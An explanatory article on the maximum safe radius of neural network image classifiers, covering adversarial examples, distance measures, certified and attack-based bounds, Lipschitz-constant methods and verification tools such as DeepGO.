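# Safe radii for neural network classifiers: estimating and certifying robustness at a single input

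## Classifiers, adversarial examples and distances between images

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Its safe radius at a given input is the largest distance within which no change to that input alters the class. Interest in safe radii dates from 2013, when two groups of researchers showed that classifiers with good test results misclassify some inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. In photographs, the differences were too small to see. Computing the safe radius exactly is infeasible for most networks of practical size, so researchers look for lower and upper bounds. They get a lower bound by proving that no change within some distance alters the class, and an upper bound by finding a change that does. This work matters most where a misclassification could cause an accident, as when a car's software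 reads a traffic sign.

### Images, networks and scores

A grey-scale image is a grid of pixels. Image files usually store the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and dividing by 255 scales the values to the range from 0 to 1. Reading the grid row by row then gives a list of n numbers, a vector x in [0,1]^n. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32×32 colour image is a vector of 3,072 numbers. Each image is a point in n-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point.

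The networks process this vector in layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, giving Wx + b. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) between the linear layers compute max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without ReLUs, the linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The function the network computes is made of many linear pieces, one for each pattern of units that are at zero.

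Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which are linear layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. During training, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a large collection of labelled images. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical small network for classifying handwritten digits. It has four convolutional layers followed by three ordinary linear ones, and it classified 99.36% of 10,000 test images correctly.

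The last layer produces one score for each class. Write F(x, c) for the score of class c. The predicted class y is the one with the largest score, and the margin is its lead over the runner-up:

margin(x) = F(x, y) − the largest F(x, c) among the other classes c.

Many networks convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, usually called confidences, but this does not change the order of the classes. Scores vary continuously with the input, so as an image changes gradually, its class cannot change until the margin reaches zero.

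For example, suppose a network with two ReLUs classifies a greyscale image of four pixels in a row, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). The first ReLU computes the score of class A, max(0, third pixel − second pixel), and the second computes the score of class B, max(0, second pixel − third pixel). The scores are 0.4 and 0, so the network predicts class A with a margin of 0.4.

### Four datasets

Most results on safe radii concern four public collections of labelled images.

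- MNIST holds grey-scale handwritten digits in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each of 28×28 pixels (784 numbers).
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each of 32×32 pixels (3,072 numbers).
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, holds 51,840 colour images of road signs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, cut them from about ten hours of video taken on German roads. The signs range from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels, and networks receive them at a fixed size, often 48×48 (6,912 numbers).
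- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, the basis of an annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, which networks commonly receive at 224×224 pixels (150,528 numbers).

### Measuring the size of a change

We need a distance between images to judge whether a change is small. Four distances are in common use, and they can give very different results. Suppose the four-pixel image above becomes x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), so the second pixel is 0.3 brighter and the third is 0.4 darker.

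| Distance | Rule | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (Hamming) | count the numbers that differ | 2 |
| L1 (Manhattan) | add up the sizes of the differences | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | square the differences, add them, take the root | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity (Chebyshev) | take the largest single difference | 0.4 |

The toy network now gives class A a score of 0 and class B a score of 0.3, so the class has flipped.

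The L0 distance is the count of numbers that differ between two images, regardless of how much they differ. For colour images, some authors count whole pixels and others count the three colour values separately, so their L0 distances can differ. A bound on the L-infinity distance limits how much each number may change, but not how many may change. Bounds on L1 and L2 limit the overall change across the image, and L2 gives more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones.

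Two distances appear often in this field, L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5. An L-infinity distance of 8/255 means that every colour value in the image can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the way from black to white. The result looks at worst like faint grain or a slight tint. The appearance of a change with an L2 distance of 0.5 depends on how it is distributed. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each changes by 0.009, a little over two brightness steps, which nobody would notice. If it is all in a single colour value, that value changes by half its range, which leaves a visible speck in one pixel.

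An L2 limit of 0.5 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times more than the L-infinity limit allows. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The size of the image also matters. On an ImageNet photograph of 224×224 pixels, an L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly changes each number by a third of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Interpreting a radius therefore requires knowing which distance it refers to and how many numbers the image has.

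### The discovery of adversarial examples

The study of these failures began in computer security, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Spammers and malware writers want to evade classifiers, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017). The attacker starts from an input that the classifier rejects and changes it step by step to lower its score, always moving in the direction in which the score falls fastest and staying within a set distance of the original input.

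They first tried this on MNIST, against a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels. Changes within an L1 distance of 5000/255, or about 19.6, made the classifier label a "3" as a "7", though the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Their more serious test used malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past the linear classifier.

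In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in deep image networks. They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the classifier puts in another class. The definition assumes that the small change does not alter the true class, which is safe enough when people cannot see any difference.

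Their method looked for the smallest L2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong class while keeping every number between 0 and 1. They could solve the problem only approximately, yet for every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Their best-known illustration shows assorted photographs that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, classifies as "ostrich" after they are altered. The typical change to each number (the root of the mean squared difference) was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps.

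Adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of the MNIST training data, built adversarial examples for a network from one half, and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out, although many readers took the results for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Research on the weakness continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its conclusion.

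Traffic sign recognition, where mistakes can be dangerous, was an early success for neural networks. Stallkamp and colleagues report that in the GTSRB contest a committee of convolutional networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human. Yet Wu and colleagues show a GTSRB sign that their network correctly classifies as "go right or straight", but as "go left or straight" after an L2 change of 0.88. Spread evenly over a 48×48 colour image, this would change each colour value by less than three brightness steps, though here only a few pixels changed. Wu and colleagues rightly call such cases somewhat artificial, because a real car would also use other sensors. Even so, a classifier that errs this easily is a weakness that the rest of the car's system should not have to compensate for.

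### Why testing altered copies is not enough

Testing a classifier on many slightly altered copies of an image can't establish that the image is safe, even if every copy keeps its class. The first reason is the number of possible copies. Within L-infinity 8/255, each number in an image file can take up to 17 values, from 8 steps below the original to 8 steps above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such numbers, so there can be as many as 17^3072 different copies, a figure with 3,780 digits, and any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

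Sampling often works well for estimating proportions in enormous populations, as in opinion polls, but the safe radius depends on whether any harmful copies exist at all. A million random copies without an error would only support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million copies are harmful.

Harmful copies can also be extremely rare yet easy to construct. In a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of n pixel values plus a constant. Suppose all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative, and every pixel value moves up or down by a small amount ε, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. If each move goes against the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the margin falls by n·w·ε. If coin tosses decide the directions, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically shifts by only about √n·w·ε. For n = 3,072, the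 worst change is about 55 times as large as a typical random one. If an image's margin is one fifth of the largest possible fall, anyone who knows the signs of the weights can flip the class using only a fifth of the permitted ε. Random moves of the full ε would flip it with a probability below one in 10^26.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the same gap in real networks, which are not linear. For one small MNIST network, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify all of them. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, left the digits barely legible, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial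 examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit.

A directed search, which uses the classifier's own scores to decide where to look next, does far better than a random one, but its failure to find a harmful copy doesn't prove that none exists. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than support vector machines. This was because the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so the search had no downhill direction to follow and stopped after a few steps. Once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often. Brau and colleagues see a similar pattern in the field's later history, in which defences repeatedly withstood the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned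 ones. Ruling out a harmful copy requires an argument that covers every image within the given distance at once.

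## The maximum safe radius and its bounds

A classifier's maximum safe radius (MSR) at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. As a minimisation:

MSR(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ whose class differs from that of x.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′ in the chosen measure. The minimum covers only possible inputs; for an image, every pixel value must lie between 0 and 1. The inputs within distance r of x form the norm ball of radius r around x. Any such ball with a radius below the MSR contains a single class, so the MSR is also the largest safe radius. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove this equivalence in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

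The targeted version counts only inputs that the classifier assigns to one chosen class c. It is useful when some errors are worse than others, for example if mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "give way" sign. The untargeted MSR is the smallest of the targeted ones. If the nearest "give way" image is at distance 3, the nearest speed limit image is at 5, and images in every other wrong class are further away, the MSR is 3. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) compute exact radii for ReLU networks this way in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. For each wrong class, a solver finds the smallest L-infinity change that makes that class's score equal to the correct class's, and the size of the smallest of these changes is the MSR.

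In practice, a search for adversarial examples has to stop at some distance d. If there are none within d, Wu and colleagues set the MSR to d^ε, which stands for a number just above d. This value means only that the MSR is more than d, so averaging it with measured radii will understate the average.

### Where the idea comes from

Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's classification. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues used the size of that change as a measure of the network, which they called "pointwise robustness". They defined it as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the L-infinity distances at which the class can change.

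Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on any one attack. Researchers at the time often trained a network on adversarial examples from some attack, ran the same attack again, and took a lower success rate as proof of greater robustness. Bastani's group showed that this can be misleading. An MNIST network that they trained further on examples from Szegedy's method looked more robust when they tested it with that method, but not when they used their own, more accurate search.

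Later papers use "pointwise robustness" in conflicting ways. Wu and colleagues use it for a property that a network has at an input if the class stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes Bastani's formula but treats the result as an upper bound from attacks. The confusion is understandable, because Bastani and colleagues could not compute their number exactly. Their algorithm searched only part of the space around each input, so it could miss the nearest adversarial example and report too large a distance. But their definition is exact, and the term is clearest when used as another name for the MSR. A network that has the yes-or-no property can be called robust within radius r.

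### A linear rule with an exact answer

Suppose a classifier takes any two real numbers, a and b, as input. It computes the score 3a + 4b − 5 and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At the point (3, 2) the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the classifier predicts A. The prediction changes only if the score falls by at least 12.

The most efficient way to lower the score depends on which distance is used. In L1, it is best to change only b, because a unit change in b can lower the score by 4, and a unit change in a by only 3. In L-infinity, both numbers can change by the full distance, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. In L2, the best direction is straight towards the boundary line, which lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit.

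| Distance | Largest fall in score per unit | MSR at (3, 2) | Nearest point in class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 12/4 = 3 | (3, −1) |
| L2 | 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (1.29, 0.29) |

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives the general formula. The radius is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is L-infinity for L1 distances, L1 for L-infinity distances, and L2 for L2 distances. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest value obtained by applying the formula to the predicted class's lead over each other class.

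Limits on the inputs can increase the MSR but never reduce it, because they only remove candidates for the nearest point. For example, if b could not be negative, the point (3, −1) would no longer count, and the nearest point in class B would be (5/3, 0), at an L1 distance of 10/3.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

For large networks, researchers usually have to bracket the MSR instead of computing it.

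A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the MSR. Suppose an analyst knows that the score at (3, 2) is 12, but knows about the weights only that neither exceeds 4 in size. A unit of L2 distance can then lower the score by at most √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66, so no point within 12/5.66 ≈ 2.12 can belong to class B. This certified radius is less than the MSR of 2.4 because the analyst had to allow for weights that the rule does not have. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most sound methods can compute only a lower bound on the MSR. These bounds can be quite loose, according to *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), so a network with a small certified radius may still have a large MSR.

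An attack distance is the distance from the input to a known adversarial example, and it is an upper bound on the MSR. An attacker who lowers only a reaches class B at (−1, 2), an L2 distance of 4. One who lowers both numbers by the same amount reaches class B at (1.29, 0.29), a distance of just under 2.43. The second attack and the analyst's certificate together show that the MSR lies between 2.12 and 2.43.

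A change larger than an upper bound can still leave the class the same. Wang and colleagues wrongly state that every such change alters it. The point (13, 12) is more than 14 away from (3, 2), yet its score of 82 puts it firmly in class A.

Some methods produce an estimate, which may be above or below the MSR. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the weights and measures how fast the score changes between randomly chosen pairs of points. The true maximum is 5 per unit of L2 distance, but the largest rate in a limited sample may be only 4.8. The estimated radius is then 12/4.8 = 2.5, and the ball of that size contains points in class B. CLEVER is the best-known method of this kind for neural networks. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports Goodfellow's finding that CLEVER can get the lower bound wrong even in theoretical settings.

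### Checking one radius at a time

Many programs check a given radius instead of computing one. Such a verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove or refute that the class is constant within that radius. It is sound if it never certifies a radius that contains an adversarial example, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", which gives no information about the maximum safe radius.

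Repeated checks can narrow down the MSR, since a network that is robust within some radius is also robust within every smaller one. For the linear rule in L2, a verifier would certify a radius of 2 and refute 3, then refute 2.5 and certify 2.25. After these four checks, the MSR lies between 2.25 and 2.5, and each further check halves the gap.

However, each check can be slow. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to determine the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images, on a network without convolutional layers. Their verifier finished 160 images within the time limit, and 185 when it reused information from earlier checks on the same image.

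A program that implements a sound method can still contain errors. Troxell and colleagues tested several verifiers on radii larger than the exact MSR, for which the correct answer is always "not robust". One popular verifier certified some of these radii because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed.

### From one input to a whole test set

An MSR describes a network at one input only. To describe the network as a whole, researchers combine results from many test inputs, and they do this in several ways that are easy to mix up. Take five invented test images:

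| Image | Classified correctly? | Certified radius | MSR | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | no | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a given size. At a radius of 0.5 it is 20%, because only image 1 meets both conditions. Image 5 has the largest certified radius but is misclassified, and Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a misclassified input guarantees only that the network's prediction stays wrong nearby.

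Of the images, 40% (images 1 and 2) are both correctly classified and truly robust within 0.5, but 60% survive the attack because it missed the adversarial examples near image 3. The true share is always at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. Papers usually report both measures, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training methods, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of inputs that are truly robust but measures it with attacks, so the published numbers may be too high. Images 2 and 3 count toward accuracy under attack but not certified accuracy, because nobody has certified them at 0.5 or found an adversarial example that close. Entesari and colleagues call the share of such inputs the certification gap.

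Bastani and colleagues proposed two other statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose MSR is at most a given size. At a size of 0.5, the frequency here is 40% (images 3 and 4). Adversarial severity is the average MSR of those inputs, which is 0.25 here. A smaller severity value is worse. They consider frequency more important, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

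The average certified radius is a poorer measure. It counts misclassified inputs as zero, so for the five images it is 0.23. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that gives every input the same class has no adversarial examples, so its radii have no upper limit, and it is still right half the time on data with two equally common classes. Using randomized smoothing, which certifies a radius by classifying many noisy copies of an input, they compared this classifier with one that was right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 100 copies per input, the better classifier had a slightly higher average radius (0.756 against 0.750). With 200 copies, the useless one had the higher average (0.913 against 0.909), as it does for any larger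 number. Sun and colleagues also found seven papers at leading conferences that claimed the best results in the field based only on this average.

### Robust but not certifiable, and the reverse

Brau and colleagues stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. Robustness is a property of the network, while certifiability depends on what someone can prove about the network.

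One of the network designs that Troxell and colleagues use to test verifiers is robust but hard to certify. Its simplest version takes a single number t between −1 and 1. One ReLU computes max(0, t + 0.5), another computes max(0, −t + 0.5), and the score of class A is the larger of the two. The score of class B is always 0. Since t + 0.5 and −t + 0.5 sum to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, so the network predicts class A for every input.

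A verifier that treats each ReLU separately will miss this. Either one can be zero for some t, so the verifier has to allow for both being zero at once and cannot rule out a tie. On 14 larger networks of this kind, with ten minutes for each, one leading verifier certified all 14, three others certified 13, 6 and 2, and a fifth could not process the networks. Whether a network can be certified therefore depends on the verifier and the time available. Ordinary networks can have the same problem. Croce and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained on adversarial examples often resisted attacks, but verifiers at the time could prove little or nothing about them.

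The linear rule is the opposite case. At the point (1, 0.51) its score is 3 + 2.04 − 5 = 0.04, so the formula certifies an L2 radius of 0.04/5 = 0.008. This radius is exact, but it is too small for the classifier to be usefully robust at that point.

### Why ReLU networks are harder than linear rules

The formula works for a linear rule because the weights are the same everywhere, so the boundary between two classes is a single flat surface. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, each covering a flat-sided region, and the rule at x holds only in the region containing x.

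Adding one ReLU to the example can make the formula overestimate the safe radius. Let the score be 3a + 4b − 5 − 20·max(0, a − 4). At (3, 2) the new term is zero, so the score is still 12 and the formula still gives 2.4. But once a exceeds 4, the score equals −17a + 4b + 75, and the nearest point in class B is about (4.78, 1.58), only 1.83 away. The ball of radius 2.4 around (3, 2) therefore contains misclassified points.

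Croce and colleagues show how to use the local rule safely by computing two distances from the input, one to the edge of its region and one to the class boundary given by the local rule. If the class boundary is closer, its distance is the exact MSR. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is a certified radius, but the MSR may be larger. This is the case in the example here, where the edge is at a distance of 1. In normally trained networks, the regions are so small that this method guarantees almost nothing. Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to have large regions, which let them find the exact MSR for some test images. The share varied between datasets and was 99% at best.

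Finding the MSR generally means examining many regions. A single ReLU creates two, but 300 can create up to 2^300. Solvers can skip most of them, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient on every network. Networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs have no linear regions to check one by one, and Entesari and colleagues consider the exact distance effectively out of reach for such networks.

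Most methods therefore compute only a bound or an estimate. Some require access to every weight in the network, while others need only the class that the network returns for each input.

| Method family | What it gives | Kind of guarantee | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast the scores can change) | lower bound | proof | scores and weights, or a design with a known constant |
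| Grid and game search | lower and upper bounds | proof, if the Lipschitz constant is valid and the grid fine enough | scores and a Lipschitz constant |
| Bound propagation (incomplete verifiers) | lower bound | proof | all weights |
| Solvers and case splitting (complete verifiers) | exact value, or bounds on both sides if time runs out | proof | all weights |
| Randomized smoothing | lower bound for the smoothed classifier, not for the original network | holds with a chosen confidence, often 99.9% | predicted classes only |
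| Sampling estimates such as CLEVER | estimate | none | scores and their rates of change |
| Adversarial attacks | upper bound | the adversarial example itself, which anyone can check | from predicted classes only to all weights, depending on the attack |

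## Certified radii from Lipschitz constants

A network's scores change at different rates in different places, but an upper limit on those rates is enough to certify a radius. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Lipschitz constants are named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician. Any number above a valid constant is also valid, but smaller constants give larger certified radii. For the linear rule 3a + 4b − 5, the smallest L2 constant is 5.

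### From a constant to a radius

Suppose the score of the predicted class y has the constant L_y, and the score of another class c has the constant L_c. If the input moves by a distance d, the first score falls by at most L_y·d and the second rises by at most L_c·d. The lead of y over c is then still at least

F(x, y) − F(x, c) − (L_y + L_c)·d.

This is positive as long as d is less than the original lead divided by L_y + L_c. The smallest such ratio over all other classes is a certified radius.

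For example, let classes A, B and C have scores of 7, 4 and 1 and Lipschitz constants of 2, 3 and 13. Class A leads B by 3, which gives 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6, and leads C by 6, which gives 6/(2 + 13) = 0.4. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.4. Class C determines the radius even though B is the runner-up, because C's score can rise much faster than B's. When all classes have the same constant, the runner-up determines the radius, which is the margin divided by twice that constant.

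Adding the constants allows for one score falling at its maximum rate while the other rises at its maximum rate, which may be impossible. Suppose class A has the score 10a + b and class B has 10a − b. Each score has an L2 constant of √101 ≈ 10.05, but A's lead is 2b, which has a constant of 2. At (a, b) = (0, 1), the lead is 2, so the sum of the constants certifies a radius of about 0.1, while the constant of the difference certifies 1, the exact MSR. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore bound the difference between each pair of scores directly.

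Another option is to use one constant for all the scores together. If the vector of scores moves by an L2 distance of at most L for each unit of L2 change in the input, the class cannot change within

margin / (√2·L),

as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove. When the input moves by d, the score vector moves by at most L·d. Let u be the fall in the predicted class's score and v the rise in a rival's. Then u² + v² is at most (L·d)², and the lead shrinks by u + v. This sum is largest when u and v are equal, each being L·d/√2, and it then comes to √2·L·d. A different rival may overtake the original runner-up, but the highest rival score cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any one rival, so the bound still holds.

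With a margin of 3 and L = 1, the formula gives a certified radius of 3/1.414 ≈ 2.12. Each score has a constant of at most 1, so dividing by the sum of the two constants would certify only 3/2 = 1.5. The first radius is larger because when the score vector moves a distance d, one score cannot fall by d while another rises by d. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, in which the divisor is L for L1 distances and 2L for L-infinity distances, provided that L is calculated using the same distance for both inputs and scores.

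### Why a large margin is not enough

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constants by ten, so the certified radii stay the same. We therefore cannot judge robustness from a margin without knowing the Lipschitz constant.

On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compare a ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image network, with a 1-Lipschitz network, whose design ensures a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula above corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Its safe radius is more than three times the ResNet's, although its margin is a thirtieth as large.

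The usual way to find a Lipschitz constant for an ordinary network is to bound each layer separately. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Adding the vector b doesn't change distances, and a ReLU has a constant of 1. Since each layer acts on the output of the one before, the product of the layers' constants is a constant for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed such products in 2013.

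The product of the layer norms is often far too large, because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs of layers would give a product of more than a million. ReLUs widen the gap, because a ReLU that stays at zero blocks all changes, but the product is the same whether or not this happens.

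Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on a small network with ordinary training. They estimated that the product was about 40 times the smallest valid constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, roughly the L2 size of changing nine pixels by one brightness step each. The DeepFool attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius.

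Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for general networks, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Researchers have instead looked for better bounds, and for networks on which the simple product works well.

### Tighter constants for ordinary networks

A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this makes it poorly suited to classifiers. An ideal classifier's scores are nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them, so the sharp transitions determine the constant used at every input, including inputs far from any transition.

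Their theorem instead uses a local constant, an upper bound on the slope of the lead (the size of its gradient, in the dual norm) everywhere within a chosen radius R of the input. The class cannot change within R or within the lead at the input divided by this bound, whichever distance is smaller. The limit at R is needed because the slope may exceed the bound farther away. The proof adds up the slope along the straight line from the input x to a point x′ within R of it. The slope never exceeds the bound on this line, so the lead falls by at most the bound times the line's length.

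The certified radius cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this limit but usually also raises the slope bound, so the theorem uses the R that gives the largest certified radius. Suppose a class leads its only rival by 6 at x, and the slope of this lead is at most 1 + R within a distance R of x. For R = 1, the slope bound is 2 and 6/2 = 3, but the certified radius is limited to 1. For R = 3, the slope bound is 4, which certifies 6/4 = 1.5. The best choice is R = 2, which certifies 6/3 = 2. If the slope reaches 12 in some distant region, a global constant certifies at most 6/12 = 0.5.

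Hein and Andriushchenko tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of the ReLU. The local constants always gave larger radii than the global ones, by a factor of about 1.4 to 5 on MNIST, depending on how they had trained the network, and about 4 to 8 on CIFAR-10. But their method of bounding the slope treats almost every path through the network separately, which takes too much computation with more layers. Fast-Lip, a 2018 algorithm for deeper ReLU networks, first identifies which ReLUs cannot switch on or off within the ball, then bounds the slope layer by layer.

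Considering all the layers together can also tighten the bounds. LipSDP, a 2019 method, uses fixed limits on the slope of each activation function. It solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices, to look for the smallest constant consistent with those limits and the weights. Entesari and colleagues describe its bounds as accurate but hard to compute for large networks.

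Entesari and colleagues propose two further improvements. The first is an "anchored" constant, which bounds how much the output can change per unit of distance between the input x and any other point, rather than between every pair of points. This bound is enough to certify a radius at x. For example, tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, has a global constant of 1 because of its slope at 0, but its anchored constant at x = 2 is below 0.582.

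The second uses curvature, the rate at which the slope itself can change. If the lead is m, its slope at x is s, and the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the lead falls by at most s·d + K·d²/2 over a distance d. Setting this equal to m and solving for d gives the radius

(√(s² + 2Km) − s) / K.

For the example above, with m = 6, s = 1 and K = 1, the radius is √13 − 1 ≈ 2.61. This is larger than the radius of 2 from the local constant, because the slope reaches its maximum only at the end of the path. The method requires smooth activation functions, since the slope of a ReLU jumps. It improves on a Lipschitz certificate only if the curvature bound is small enough.

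### DeepGO: searching with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant can also guide a search for the smallest lead over each rival class within a region. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the whole region is safe. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a program based on this idea.

Suppose only one pixel may change, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 4. The program runs the network at both ends and finds leads of 2 and 1. The lead can fall no faster than 4 per unit from either end, so the program draws a line falling at that rate from each. The lines cross at a pixel value of 0.625 and a height of −0.5. The true minimum is therefore at least −0.5, which doesn't yet rule out a change of class.

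The program next runs the network at 0.625. If the lead there is 0.8, the same construction gives a crossing height of 0.15 in each of the two shorter intervals. After three runs, the minimum lead must lie between 0.15 and 0.8, so no value of this pixel changes the class. In general, the program keeps running the network at the lowest crossing, and the lower and upper bounds converge. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* describes the same procedure, which stops when the gap between the bounds falls below a chosen tolerance.

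With several pixels, the search becomes nested. For each value it tries for the first pixel, the program has to search over the second, and for each value of the second, over the third. If every search took ten runs, five pixels would need 100,000 runs and ten pixels would need ten billion. The number of runs does not depend directly on the size of the network, which was an advantage over the solvers of the time, and the method works with any layers that have a Lipschitz constant. But *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the number of input dimensions that may change severely limits the method. DeepGO can therefore handle a large network when only a few pixels may change, but not when all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may change.

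The bounds also depend on the constant being valid. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* estimates it during the search by multiplying the steepest slope observed so far by a factor greater than 1. This is convenient when the weights are unavailable, but an underestimate can make the lower bound wrong. Grid search, covered in the next section, also depends on a valid constant.

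### Networks with a constant of 1

The product of the layers' constants works well if every layer is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances, so all its singular values are 1. The product of the layers' norms is therefore 1 at any depth, and no layer shrinks a change that another has enlarged. With a suitable activation function, the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, and a certified radius is the margin divided by √2, which can be computed in a single run of the network.

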